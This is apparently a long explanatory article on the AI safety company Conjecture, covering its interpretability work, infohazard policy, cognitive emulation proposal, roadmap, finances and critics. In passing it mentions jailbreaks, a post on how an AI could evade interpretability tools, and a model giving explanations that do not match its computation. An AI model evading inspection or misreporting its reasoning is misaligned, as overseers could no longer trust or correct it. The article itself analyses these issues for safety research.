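Leahy sounded quite different a month after the talk. In *Connor Leahy on the State of AI and Alignment Research*, a Future of Life Institute podcast published on 20 April 2023, he called interpretability "definitely something worth working on" and said that people at Conjecture were still doing it. He also recommended it to anyone who wanted to work on AI safety but didn't know where to start. He said interpretability would not solve alignment by itself and would probably not be ready in time, but he expected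 cognitive emulation to be late as well.

His warning about publication explains part of the difference, since someone can think research is worth doing but dangerous to publish. It does not explain why he would send beginners into the field, because they normally have to publish to find work. Perhaps his view hardened between April and August, when he wrote the summary. Either way, a belief that interpretability is harmful probably did not drive the decision in February.

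### The infohazard policy

Conjecture had voiced the worry behind the political argument long before the talk. In April 2022, it wrote in the comments under its launch announcement that serious work on aligning current models was "almost guaranteed" to turn up ideas for making AI more capable. The founders chose to do the research anyway and control who heard about the results.

Conjecture published its infohazard policy on 29 July 2022. The policy covered only information that could speed up the development of AGI, such as a faster way to train networks, or even the fact that Conjecture was interested in a known technique for doing so. Each project was labelled secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, only members of named groups, such as Conjecture and another lab, could know about a private one, and anyone could know about a public one.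 A new project that might conceivably make AI more capable started as secret. Members of a private project could publish it only if they all agreed and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approved.

Conjecture justified the lists with a calculation. If each of 30 employees independently has a 99 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 74 percent. At 95 percent each it falls to 21 percent, and at 90 percent to 4 percent. Leahy, as coordinator, had access to everything. The company would dismiss anyone, including its leaders, who leaked on purpose.

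Readers worried mainly about speed. One pointed out that decisions by consensus and consultation with outsiders could delay a project by months. The same reader thought Leahy would find it hard to plan if nobody else knew all the secrets, and suggested that a second person should know them. By November, no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy, and Conjecture noted that other developers were releasing more capable models as fast as before. If secrecy at one company could not slow the others, the founders had some reason to prefer research that did not produce dangerous secrets, but they didn't give this as a reason for the change.

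The policy also limits what outsiders can conclude, because Conjecture may have had interpretability results it never released. Those results could have made its leaders more hopeful or more worried than the published work suggests.

### Replies and later evidence

A reader commented on *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* that moving data in and out of a network is slow, so an AGI would do better to improve its own network than to store its thoughts elsewhere. Leahy strongly disagreed, but accepted that their disagreement depended on this point and that he might be wrong. Agents that keep notes, run code and pass tasks to copies of themselves are now common, which supports him. Still, his argument shows only that studying the network is not enough. An AI has to read its notes to use them, and a researcher can examine what happens in the network when it does.

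The political argument is harder to test. *Barriers* appeared during a wider debate about the field, which Charbel-Raphaël had set off that month. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël complained that the research encouraged people to build dangerous AI first and align it afterwards, instead of building systems that were safe by design. One reader distrusted any argument that useful work is bad because it might encourage others to do something bad, and replied that understanding the inside of a network is how to make it safe by design. That reply also applies to Leahy, since the designers of a cognitive emulation would need to understand any neural networks they used as components.

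Researchers in the field accept that the risk exists. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists capability gains and dual use among the dangers, alongside benefits for understanding and controlling AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an April 2025 essay that looking inside models might let developers block all "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. He also wrote that better interpretability would help companies use AI in finance and other settings where mistakes are serious. That gives companies a commercial reason to pay for oversight, contrary to what Leahy expected, but also a way to sell more powerful systems, as he feared.

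Leahy's two complaints about the field are also in tension. In November 2022 he and his colleagues wrote that their interpretability work had almost no practical use, but research that gives nobody new abilities can hardly speed up AI. He could answer that one good trick may be enough to improve a model, whereas ruling out deception requires understanding nearly everything about it. This is a serious argument, but it needs examples of interpretability results that did speed up AI, and his written summary contains none.

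Later evidence has mostly supported the doubts about progress. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argued that years of effort had failed to explain how AI systems behave. Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, also became less hopeful. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reported that he considered the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead" and saw no way to understand deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. According to 80,000 Hours, which produces Wiblin's podcast, Nanda still thought the research very useful, though not in the way he had first expected. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* says that researchers have given up on finding one technique for everything, and that the field is exciting again now that they combine many. None of this shows that interpretability made the world less safe, and the founders could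 not have known any of it in February 2023.

### The founders' later account

In a February 2024 article on Conjecture's website, Leahy described interpretability, simulators and the company's other early research as part of "many months of dead ends" that had finally led to cognitive emulation. By then the company had fully committed to cognitive emulation, and he was writing partly to attract business customers, so he had good reason to present the earlier work as a search that had succeeded. "Dead end" is also a poor description of sparse autoencoders, which other groups had taken much further by then.

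In the article, Leahy dated the first ideas for cognitive emulation to late summer 2022, some months before the retrospective. If he remembered correctly, the founders already had an alternative in mind when they judged their interpretability work harshly. He also wrote that they weren't sure of the new direction until about early 2024. So they made cognitive emulation their main programme before they knew whether it would work, and while their interpretability researchers were still getting results.

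## What was cognitive emulation, and how was it meant to work?

Cognitive emulation, or CoEm, was a plan to build AI from small steps that resemble human reasoning and combine them with ordinary software, so that people could follow what a system did and know its limits in advance. Conjecture wanted systems about as capable as humans, which could help researchers solve alignment before anyone built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. This was an easier goal than a fully aligned AGI that people could safely leave to run by itself, which Conjecture did not expect CoEm to produce. The February 2023 proposal is only a few pages long and has no technical design, because Conjecture did not want to help companies racing to build powerful AI. Leahy's interviews and two later company documents provide some of the missing details.

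### Magic and boundable systems

Developers train large language models end to end, adjusting all the weights together to improve the final output. Nobody specifies the steps in between or can reliably trace them afterwards. Conjecture called such computation "Magic", meaning that it works but nobody knows how or why. It described systems that depend heavily on Magic as Magical. By this definition, most modern AI is Magical, and so is much of human intuition.

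Conjecture complained that developers made AI more capable by adding what it called "Magic". Developers could not use the known scaling laws to predict which new abilities a larger model would have, and users were still discovering things GPT-3 could do long after its release. A company that does not know what its current model can do is unlikely to know when the next one will become dangerous.

Conjecture wanted boundable systems instead. A system is boundable if someone can say, before running it, what it won't be able to do. An engineer can promise that a lift won't leave its shaft whichever buttons people press, but nobody could have made a comparable promise about GPT-3. Conjecture hoped that engineers who understood each part of an AI system could keep the whole within the range of human abilities, and that users wouldn't accidentally push it out of that range.

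A CoEm was supposed to be a system that people could understand directly, and building one did not require copying the brain. Conjecture did not mind whether a given step ran on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it did what a human reasoner would logically do and nothing unexpected happened in the background. The economist Robin Hanson had used the word "em" for a simulation of a particular person's brain, which one might trust because one trusts the person, but which would be as opaque as the original.

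Some Magic would remain, so engineers would have to minimize it and mark where it was. Conjecture compared this to the programming language Rust, which normally prevents certain dangerous memory errors. Programmers who need to work without that protection must label the code "unsafe", so anyone looking for the cause of a crash knows where to start.

Conjecture also expected a CoEm to be easy to direct. People can work hard at almost anything, from designing experiments to beating a video game speed record by one second. The company thought it could reproduce this flexibility while mostly leaving out human emotions and desires.

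Conjecture wanted to stay close to human abilities because laws, audits and management have developed around people. Its proposed test was that any safety scheme that relies on humans should work in much the same way if CoEms replaced them. The first reader to comment on Conjecture's post objected that nobody knows how to build safe institutions out of humans either, citing the race between AI companies. Another replied that food and medicine are much safer than they were in Victorian times.

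Speed is a harder problem for the test, and hardly any AI worth building would pass in full. Many institutions work partly because people are slow. An office where every employee read a thousand pages a minute and answered every email immediately would behave very differently, even if their thoughts were perfectly human.

### Checking a contract in two ways

The following example is illustrative, not one of Conjecture's designs. A firm will sign a supply contract only if it can never owe the supplier more than £100,000 and can leave within 60 days. The contract sets an annual fee of £40,000. Clause 9 limits what the firm can owe to three times the fee, and clause 12 lets it leave with 60 days' notice. But clause 17, among the miscellaneous provisions, allows the contract to end only on the last day of a calendar quarter.

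The contract breaks both rules. The firm could owe 3 × £40,000 = £120,000. If the 60 days run out on 1 July, the contract continues until 30 September, which is 151 days after the firm gave notice.

Suppose the firm gives the contract and its rules to a single large model. The model returns an answer, that the liability is too high but the notice period is fine, with a paragraph of reasons. The firm's lawyer can read both and run the model again to check whether it gives the same answer. If she has a copy of the model, she can also look at its weights, but she won't learn anything useful about clause 17 from them.

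The written reasons are weaker evidence than they appear. In *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), an interview with Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Leahy pointed out that GPT-4 would give a plausible explanation of its own answer and then, if asked to try again, a completely different one. Neither explanation had to match the computation that produced the answer. The lawyer can use the model's reasons as suggestions, but she has to read the contract herself to be sure of the result.

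A CoEm-style system would divide the work:

| Step | Who or what does it | What the lawyer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Split the contract into clauses | Ordinary program | The code and the list of clauses |
| Label each clause "fee", "liability", "ending" or "other" | Small language model | The label on every clause |
| Copy out each amount and period, with the words it came from | Small language model | Each figure next to its source |
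| Confirm that those words appear in the contract | Ordinary program | The code and any mismatch |
| Calculate the results and compare them with the firm's rules | Ordinary program | The arithmetic |
| Accept or reject the contract | The lawyer | The whole record |

This system can make the same mistake. If the small model labels clause 17 "other", the program compares 60 days with the limit of 60 and passes the contract on that rule. But the lawyer can now see where the error came from. She can correct the label, tell the system to look for restrictions on end dates, and rerun it on last year's contracts to check whether it made the same mistake there.

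It is also easy to limit what the system can do. The labelling model can only choose one of four words, and no part of the system has access to email or the firm's bank account. Whatever happens inside the two models, the system cannot sign the contract or pay anybody, though it can still mislead the lawyer with a wrong label.

A large model might well have caught clause 17 without help, and might make fewer mistakes overall. Conjecture was betting that knowing how a system works and where it fails is worth some loss of performance.

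### From one task to a general system

Contract checking is narrow, and companies had combined programs and models in this way before. Conjecture wanted the same properties in a system that could do almost any intellectual work. In the interview with Greenberg, Leahy described asking a finished CoEm to write a computer program. The user would get the program along with a trace recording the evidence, reasoning and decisions that had actually led to it. The user could pick any decision and ask what it was based on, down to individual facts and logical steps.

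Leahy thought this was possible because human science already works that way. He did not know how his own computer worked in detail, but somebody had understood each part and explained it to others in words, diagrams or code. Thousands of people could not have built the machine together if one essential step had existed only as a hunch nobody could explain. He concluded that AI could reach human levels of science and engineering without reasoning that people cannot follow.

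This is a good argument that understandable steps can go a long way, but it also counts against the idea that they keep a system within bounds. Human scientists developed nuclear weapons through explainable steps. Human science is limited partly because there are few scientists and they work slowly. A computer that took millions of explainable steps a day could produce something no institution was prepared for, even if it kept a complete record of how it had done so.

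Leahy accepted some of this. He first described the aim as building systems "as smart as humans and no smarter", but withdrew the phrase when Greenberg observed that even old chess computers were superhuman at chess. He preferred to say that a CoEm would solve problems the way humans do. It might work without sleep and amount to a thousand extra people, but it should not be able to invent anything the mathematician John von Neumann could not have. He did not explain how an engineer would check this.

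He also said that a CoEm would do what its user asked, including harmful things. It would not be an agent with its own goals, so a person would have to give it a purpose. If someone put it in a loop that kept setting it new tasks, and told it to develop nanotechnology, its bounds would no longer hold, and he expected the result to be fatal. Developers would therefore have to guard it as closely as states guard their most dangerous secrets.

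*A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* (April 2023) discussed this weakness. It quoted Leahy's remark on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023), that one could probably make a CoEm superhuman just by "changing variables". If a CoEm's safety depended on careful owners keeping it locked away, the public would have to take that safety on trust, much as with any other company's AI. Competitors who learned that the design worked might also copy it without the precautions.

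Conjecture could reply that careful owners would at least have a way to use a CoEm safely, whereas nobody knew how to use a very powerful opaque model safely. It described the proposal as a way to get from certain disaster to a situation in which disaster is avoidable. That would be a real improvement, but much less of one than a system with built-in limits, because by Leahy's account a CoEm's limits were settings that its owner could change.

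### What critics objected to

Most readers wanted to know what Conjecture was going to do, and they asked for an example of an experiment, a list of the components and an explanation of how the company would reduce Magic. Three of them published a list of such questions in March 2023. One commenter said the proposal was a set of desirable properties that left out the "how".

Conjecture withheld the details in line with its infohazard policy. It may have been right to do so, but outsiders could not judge whether the design was promising. In July 2023, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* said that CoEm was, to the company's knowledge, the only AI architecture that limited what systems could do and made their reasoning understandable. The company published no experiment to support this claim.

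A more basic difficulty is that human-like outputs need not come from human-like reasoning. A language model trained on human writing can produce a convincing legal argument without reasoning as a lawyer would. Conjecture agreed, and said in the introduction that the logic of large language models was entirely different from human thought. Its answer was to have engineers write out the reasoning explicitly and give each model only a small part of it, rather than rely on outputs that looked human.

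That helps with the order of the steps but not with the steps themselves. The clause-labelling model could agree with lawyers on all 10,000 contracts in a test and still be responding to a phrase that happens to occur in those contracts, in which case it may fail on the next one. The best argument for the pipeline is that smaller steps are easier to test thoroughly, but this does not make the model's reasoning human.

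Greenberg raised a related problem. Scientists often follow a hunch they cannot explain and only afterwards produce an argument that others can check. If the hunch is the hard part, the language models in a CoEm might do all the important reasoning while the readable software merely passes along their results. Conjecture had used chess as its example of human-like skill, but one of its readers, an amateur player, wrote that he looked only a few moves ahead and that most of his ability came from an opaque sense of which positions were good.

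Leahy largely agreed with Greenberg about hunches. He thought rebuilding human intuition in a form people could understand might take 50 years, and he was willing to use language models for intuition in the meantime. But he believed that people exaggerate the role of lone genius, because most of science happens on paper and between people. He also thought language carries so little information at a time that whatever people communicate through it has to be fairly simple. An unexplained idea can do limited harm if others must be able to check it before they act on it.

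How well this works depends on the task. A chemist can test a hunch about a compound in the laboratory, and a program can check a model's arithmetic, but it's much harder to check a hunch about whom to hire or whether a rival is bluffing. Leahy had mentioned running a company as a possible use for a CoEm. In that role, the pipeline could record that a model rated a partner trustworthy, but nobody would have a good way to find out why.

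Other readers doubted that CoEm could keep up with AI that had no such restrictions. Conjecture admitted that its path was slower. It compared CoEm to Deep Blue, the chess computer that IBM's engineers built with a great deal of specialised human work, and it compared the usual way of building AI to AlphaZero, a simpler and much stronger system that taught itself to play. One commenter said they would have liked the project much more if Conjecture had announced it seven years earlier.

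Leahy's answer in the interview was that governments should stop the race, which would give slower methods time to catch up. CoEm's prospects therefore depended on rules that no country had adopted. This gave the founders a reason to campaign whether or not their own research was going well.

The objection most relevant to Conjecture's change of direction came from a reader who argued that a small group contributes most by making parts that others can add to their own work, as Conjecture had done with interpretability and simulators. The reader thought CoEm was so separate from everyone else's research that it would matter only if the company was extraordinarily successful. Another reader saw this as an advantage, because few people attempt projects that will probably fail but would be very valuable if they worked.

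The first reader had the stronger argument. Outsiders had repeated the company's sparse autoencoder experiment and built on the method within a year, even though the original result was incomplete. CoEm, which replaced that research, needed to work as a whole, so an incomplete version would have given outsiders far less to use, especially since Conjecture kept the details secret.

### The roadmap of December 2024

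Nearly two years after the proposal, Leahy and Alfour (2024) described a five-phase route to CoEm in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. They now presented the problem as one of software engineering. They used "cognitive software" to mean programs for tasks that someone could write on a sheet of paper and give to an intern, but could not express in ordinary code.

The first two phases were about tools. Conjecture had built a platform called Tactics, on which developers could write and run small AI programs without managing servers and databases. It had also designed CTAC, a programming language with instructions to language models built in. Leahy and Alfour took the idea from Ltac, a language for writing proofs in the proof checker Coq. In Ltac, the single word "try" runs a step and restores the earlier state of the proof if the step fails. Leahy and Alfour wanted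 equally simple commands for AI programs, for example one that checks the recent record of a run and stops for a human if something seems wrong.

In the third phase, systems would take on more tasks by adding readable code while the underlying model stayed the same. The inspiration was Voyager, a research project in which GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing short programs. Voyager saved these programs as skills and could reuse them in new ones. GPT-4 acted in the game only through this code, so a person could review a skill before it ran, interrupt it while it ran, or study the record afterwards.

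Voyager also showed how a collection of short, readable programs can become a mess. It began with sensible skills such as "craftChest" and later added ones such as "mineFiveCoalOresV2" and "catchFiveFishSafely". Leahy and Alfour called this the key problem of the phase. They proposed better testing, debugging tools and measures of complexity, but did not claim to have solved it.

The fourth phase, the most original part of the roadmap, dealt with the models themselves. Leahy and Alfour imagined an "Empty Language Model", which would first learn patterns of language and reasoning but no facts. Developers would then teach it one fact at a time, check what else it had inferred from each, and undo the lesson if they didn't like the result. With such a model, the firm in the contract example could know exactly which legal knowledge its labelling model had. This would have reduced the Magic inside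 the components, which the original proposal had barely addressed.

Leahy and Alfour wrote that training a new model was too expensive for Conjecture, and invited readers to fund it. The training would have tested the company's most ambitious technical idea, but nearly three years of investor funding had not covered it. Conjecture worked instead on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further.

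CoEm itself was the fifth phase. Leahy and Alfour said they had done a fair amount of work on it, and suggested that future systems might capture the informal tricks mathematicians use to find proofs. They put off the questions of what human cognition is and how to emulate it. The roadmap made the tools and the order of work much clearer, but it did not show that any general system could be bounded.

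The roadmap also disappointed some of the company's old audience. On a forum where it was posted as *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, a reader complained that Conjecture had "lost the plot" by turning from the danger that AI might kill everyone to attacking AI-generated art and useful coding assistants. This is a little unfair, since the roadmap opens with a warning that humanity would probably not survive being replaced by AI, but much of it does concern bad software and the decline of the internet. Leahy and Alfour believed that the same engineering would make AI more useful and safer. That is plausible for ordinary faults, but much less certain for a system that could outwit the people who inspect it.

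### Beside the agents of 2026

In its July 2023 introduction to cognitive emulation, Conjecture described a "risky default path" in which developers train the most powerful general model they can, build agents on top of it, and connect these to tools and the open internet. It wanted developers to use language models sparingly, train them for specific tasks, and keep a person in charge. The industry took the default path, and the leading AI agents of 2026 run on large models trained end to end. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

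Leahy had expected this. In the 2023 interview he described trying AutoGPT, an early program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. He told it to do an impressive piece of science. It searched the web, opened a page, saved a note that a certain class of compounds looked promising against cancer, and then looked for papers about them. He thought the program was still too primitive to be dangerous, but that building much stronger ones was only a matter of engineering.

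He was right about the engineering. He also expected that within a couple of years, either such agents would kill everyone, governments or other events would slow AI down, or some laboratory would build a system that was safe in careful hands. More than three years later, none of these has clearly happened. Capable agents are widely used, and the methods for controlling them are still imperfect.

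The readers who expected CoEm to lose to less restricted systems were also right. But this is little evidence about whether it would have been safer, because nobody has built a general CoEm to compare with a modern agent. A slower, better understood system might still be preferable for running a power grid, even if no software company would choose it for writing code.

Current agents have some of the features that Conjecture wanted. They write code that people can read and leave records of the tools they use. Developers also use ordinary software, such as automated tests and access limits, to constrain the opaque model. The main difference is that an agent's model chooses the steps, whereas in the contract pipeline a program fixes their order and calls a model only for particular judgements. An agent's record therefore shows what it did but is a much less reliable guide to why.

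For some work this may not matter. Coq, which Leahy and Alfour admired, accepts any valid proof, however it was found. An opaque model can search for the proof by methods no human would recognise, and a small, well-understood program can check every line. Mathematicians who want to be sure a theorem is true do not need the model to think like them. Human-like reasoning would be most valuable where no such check exists, as in judging people or planning a company's future. Conjecture would also have found those tasks the hardest to divide into steps a person could verify.

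## How did the company try to earn money, and how did it end?

Conjecture's first product was a transcription service for consumers. A year later, the company was offering businesses AI systems that it said would do routine tasks without mistakes. Neither seems to have earned much. The most detailed outside assessment of the company is from June 2023, when two anonymous authors published *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. They objected to its research, its lack of safeguards against investor pressure, its fast growth and the way it presented itself.

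### Lemma Labs and Verbalize

When Conjecture launched in April 2022, its founders planned to have a separate team build products on the company's internal models. That team had only just started work by November, when Conjecture wrote that it had some early demos and was setting up a product arm with its own brand, Lemma Labs. The team planned to build many demos quickly, try them on a community of testers and develop the ones people liked. It would use the software Conjecture had written to run large models for its researchers, but would not take resources away from their work.

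The founders wished they had built products earlier and courted venture capital, because they had come to believe that donors could not pay for alignment research on the scale they wanted. They had spent much of 2022 approaching the usual funders of alignment research, which took longer than they expected and kept senior staff from other work. For a few months they had also tried too hard to make their research easy for funders to follow, which they thought had slowed them down.

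The critics wrote more bluntly that Conjecture had tried to raise a Series B, usually a start-up's second large funding round, from investors sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that supplies much of the money and staff in AI safety. They said the round largely failed and the company turned to venture capital. Conjecture did not address this in its reply, but it mentioned that in August 2022, three months before FTX collapsed, it had discussed its plans with the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's philanthropic fund, and about 15 people who recommended grants for the fund. So Conjecture stepped up its product work after donors had given it less than it wanted.

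Conjecture released its first product, Verbalize, in early 2023. It was an online service that turned recordings into text. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, it was easy to use but no more powerful than free models such as OpenAI's Whisper, although the critics knew of no careful comparison. Otter, Fireflies and Gong already sold competing services. The critics estimated that a third of the staff worked on products, which would have been about seven people.

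Transcription was consistent with Conjecture's promise not to build models beyond the state of the art for the sake of its products, because a transcription service does not need the most capable language model. For the same reason, many other companies could offer one.

The promise was weaker than it sounds, because Conjecture had agreed only not to be the first to reach a new level of capability. If a rival released a model twice as capable as any before it, Conjecture could build an equally capable one without breaking its word. In February 2024 Leahy listed building "state of the art language models" among the company's achievements, without saying which models he meant. By the end of that year the exact terms mattered little, because Conjecture was short of money and considered training a new model too expensive.

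### Selling cognitive emulation to businesses

By early 2024 Conjecture was trying to sell the results of its research programme. Leahy wrote on Conjecture's website that the company was working with its "first enterprise customers" and wanted a few more that needed highly reliable AI. He promised that a CoEm system would perform each basic step of a job with "perfect accuracy". He admitted that it might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but said it would complete ten simple tasks in order, every time.

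Businesses have good reason to want this because errors add up over a long job. If a system gets each step right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes ten steps correctly only 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it completes ten steps correctly 90 percent of the time, but 100 steps only 37 percent of the time.

However, no amount of testing can show that a language model never makes a mistake. If a step works 10,000 times in a row, its true error rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a job with 1,000 such steps would go wrong about a quarter of the time. Perfect accuracy is a realistic aim for the parts of a system that are ordinary code, but for the parts that depend on a language model it was a sales claim, and Leahy gave no test results to support it.

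He was not surprised that customers wanted the same reliability he was pursuing for safety. But their needs overlapped only partly with his safety goals. A firm that buys a contract checker cares whether it misses a clause. It has much less reason to pay for proof that the checker could never design a weapon, the kind of limit that had originally made CoEm interesting as a safety proposal. Customers could therefore fund the development of dependable components without funding the harder research on keeping a general system within bounds.

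Leahy named no customers and gave no sales figures, but the company's accounts show that its cash fell by £4.8 million during 2024. That is £240,000 for each of its 20 staff, which could easily have covered all the salaries, offices and computing. If it did, sales covered very little of the company's costs. Some of the money may have gone to repaying debts, in which case sales covered more. Either way, Conjecture was still relying mainly on money it had raised earlier. By December 2024 it was also promoting its developer tools, Tactics and CTAC.

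### The critique and its reception

One of the two critics was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other was a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They stayed anonymous because they thought signing would be professionally unwise. They sent Conjecture a draft before publication. The company's leaders called it a "hit piece", declined to answer it line by line, and asked the critics to rewrite it as a list of questions or at least make it more balanced. The critics made the tone more neutral in places and published the reply in full.

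A few days later they also softened their main recommendation, from advising people against working at Conjecture to saying that most other AI safety organisations would generally be a better choice. Readers were divided, and one noted that the critique had 154 points from 136 votes on the EA Forum but only 24 from 105 on LessWrong.

### Was the research too weak?

The critics thought that most of Conjecture's published research was of low quality. They said the posts left assumptions unstated, relied on selected evidence and did not make clear how confident the researchers were. They thought all the posts together would at best have made a workshop paper, which is held to a much lower standard than a major conference paper. They blamed this partly on the leaders' lack of research experience, and recommended mentors and internal peer review.

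They preferred the work of Redwood Research, which had received about as much money. Its researchers had traced how a small language model works out which person's name should complete a sentence. They had also developed a way to test such explanations by replacing the activations that should not matter if the explanation is right and checking whether the model still behaves the same.

Conjecture agreed that its output had been weak and said it had already admitted this publicly. It objected that the critics were attacking its old strategies and had not engaged with its current one. This objection was only partly fair, because Conjecture had kept the details of cognitive emulation secret. The critics suggested that it share those details with a small group of trusted researchers, which would have let some outsiders assess the work without full publication.

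A commenter called Marius made a better defence, pointing out that Conjecture had labelled most of its results as preliminary and was looking for rare big successes. A group with that strategy will have little to show until it finds one, so he thought people should judge how it searched and how it reacted to failure. He also knew independent researchers who had changed direction because of Conjecture's work on singular values and sparse coding.

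Another commenter asked whether donors should then pay anybody who claimed to be looking for a big success. The critics added that $10 million and a team of 20 were a lot to devote to speculation, and that the theory team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit they admired, had only three members. Marius replied that about eight people at Conjecture had worked on the public research, and not full-time. By his count, Conjecture's research team was less than three times the size of the Center's theory team, but the company had still spent money on the rest of its staff.

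Some of the criticism came from people who liked the company, and sympathetic readers disagreed about which of its results were valuable. A friend of Leahy's who knew the founders from EleutherAI wrote that its public research gave little reason to recommend the company. The friend thought only a few posts were as good as expected, such as the ones on polytopes and on how an AI could evade interpretability tools. The founders had been dissatisfied with both. Another reader considered *Simulators* the most important conceptual breakthrough of 2022.

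The critics were not always careful with evidence themselves. They wrote that *Simulators* ended by suggesting that a model that took on the persona of a superintelligent AI would be superintelligent, but one reader replied that this claim appears nowhere in the essay. The critics also discussed *Simulators*, the polytope work and the infohazard policy in detail because Conjecture's leaders had been excited about them in 2022. They mentioned sparse autoencoders only in passing, although other laboratories were about to adopt the method.

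Marius's argument therefore looks stronger now than it did in 2023. By the standard he proposed, Conjecture had found at least one idea that changed what other researchers did. But Lee Sharkey, who led that work, had already left with many other interpretability researchers, so its success was a poor guide to what the remaining staff would produce. Someone deciding in June 2023 whether to work there had good reason to share the critics' doubts.

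### Could it resist pressure from investors?

Conjecture had said that being a company would let it raise money quickly and keep its freedom. The critics doubted that it could do both for long. To raise more money, it would need results that impressed investors, and as far as the critics knew, many of its backers had little interest in alignment. They cited Nat Friedman, who had expressed scepticism about AI safety and strongly supported open-source AI, whereas Conjecture kept its results secret by default.

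The critics also argued that if Conjecture built a popular service on its own model, a competitor could copy the service with a better model rented from OpenAI. Conjecture would then have to train a better model, which would add to the race between AI companies, or rent one, which would help pay for that race. The critics thought the company would probably get stuck with its products eventually and decide to scale up its language models.

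According to critics, venture investors owned about a third of Conjecture and the founders held most of the votes. The infohazard policy was only an internal rule, so Leahy or a majority of the owners could cancel it. Since only Leahy could see every project, employees might not know enough to object if the company began doing something dangerous. The critics took this seriously because employee protests had sometimes changed policy at other companies, as when Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military AI programme.

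The critics recommended "springing governance", in which control of a company passes to outsiders when an agreed event occurs. For example, the founders might keep their votes until Conjecture had raised $100 million, and then hand them to an independent board. They would keep their shares and any profits from them, but could no longer decide alone what a much more powerful company should do. The critics also had serious concerns about OpenAI and Anthropic, but thought both had better formal structures than Conjecture.

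Conjecture replied that the critics were blaming the wrong companies. It argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because their leaders wanted to, not because investors demanded it, and that anyone worried about the race should therefore campaign for a ban. Even if Conjecture was right about the large companies' motives, that does not explain what would have stopped it from joining them. If founders' ambitions can be more dangerous than investors' demands, as Conjecture argued, that is a reason to limit the founders' power.

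One commenter found it absurd to hold up OpenAI as an example, and thought that having any infohazard policy put Conjecture far ahead of both larger companies. The critics answered that the policy had no legal force. An internal rule can stop a careless employee from leaking a discovery, and the founders' votes could stop investors from changing the rule. The lack of legal force matters because the founders could still drop the rule themselves if they changed their minds or ran short of money.

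The critics' forecast did not come true. Conjecture struggled to earn money, but it turned to selling systems that used language models sparingly instead of competing with larger ones. The founders' convictions were probably a large part of the reason. The company also lacked the money to compete at the frontier, so nobody can tell how well the founders' control would have protected it if a product had been a great success.

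### Did it grow too fast?

Conjecture started with eight people, including the founders, and in November 2022 it was hiring for at least nine more positions. The critics counted at least 22 employees on LinkedIn in June 2023, most of whom had joined the year before. Leahy put the number at 20 in February 2024. Nearly all of this growth came before the company had settled on a research direction or had a product that sold.

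The critics considered this a mistake. Start-ups usually try to stay small until they find something customers want, because a small team can change course more easily. In a larger one, managers spend more time on administration and people defend the projects they already work on. The critics thought the problem was worse in alignment research, where it is much harder to tell whether an idea is working than whether a product sells. They advised Conjecture to stop hiring junior staff and consider shrinking the team.

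The critics added that the founders had little experience of running a growing research organisation. Alfour had the most relevant background, since Marigold had more than 30 staff. Leahy and Black had mainly helped to run EleutherAI. The critics believed that Conjecture had planned to grow even faster, and slowed down in 2023 mainly because it could not raise enough money.

Conjecture did not answer this charge directly, but said it was willing to change its strategy and had done so before. Some readers defended the growth. One thought Conjecture needed many engineers because it wanted to stay only slightly behind the state of the art. Another argued that it should have had even more staff and money, since few other groups were attempting anything so ambitious. But a third reader worried that new employees would weaken the company's habits of secrecy, on which its whole approach depended.

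The company's earlier change of direction gives some support to both sides. Conjecture replaced its main research programme in February 2023, so its size had not stopped it from changing course. But many of the people it had hired for the old programme then left. The two researchers who wrote *Simulators* as janus had already left in late 2022. If the founders had tested their ideas with a smaller team first, they might have lost fewer of the people who produced the company's best-known work.

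### Did it tell everyone the same story?

The critics accused Conjecture of describing itself differently to different audiences. Several sources had told them that it claimed to be much more focused on products when talking to investors than when talking to effective altruists. One AI safety researcher recalled Leahy saying he would tell investors that the company was very interested in products, although it was mainly working on safety. The critics had also heard that Conjecture presented its staff to government officials as leading experts in AI safety, which the critics did not think they were.

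If the first claim were true, it would be a problem of governance as well as honesty. Investors who had paid for a product company could reasonably have demanded one later, and the founders would have had a weaker case for resisting. But the two critics were anonymous and kept their sources confidential, so readers had to take the claim on trust.

Conjecture replied that it could not respond to the claims about private conversations because the critics had hidden too many details. It also believed most of the critique came from the confidential discussions of August 2022, and offered to publish those if the other participants agreed. The critics answered that more than 90 percent of their text came from public information and their own impressions. They removed two details that might have come from the discussions, but said their evidence about investors came from elsewhere.

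Current and former employees, however, had told Marius that Leahy was very open with investors about wanting to reduce the risk of human extinction, and Marius thought all the investors knew what they were paying for. The critics then clarified that they believed Leahy's pitch had given the impression that products came first, not that he had hidden his interest in safety. Both accounts could be true, because Leahy could have been honest about his motives and still have exaggerated how soon the company would have something to sell.

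The public evidence fits this milder reading. When Leahy advertised for business customers in February 2024, he wrote openly about the danger from AI and joked that Earth might not be "renewed for another season". A company trying to hide its safety work from customers would be unlikely to have published this. But he also called cognitive emulation a technological breakthrough, describing it much more confidently than Conjecture had to alignment researchers a year earlier.

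The claim about government officials was weaker. A reader asked what the critics meant by experts "with stature". The critics replied that they ranked Conjecture below several other organisations because of its research, and that senior researchers had given them a similar impression. Another reader, from a university alignment group, considered this the wrong test because officials need someone who understands AI, has thought hard about its dangers and knows the range of opinion in the field. This reader thought Leahy did fairly well by that standard, and that the number of people who were clearly more expert was closer to ten than to a hundred.

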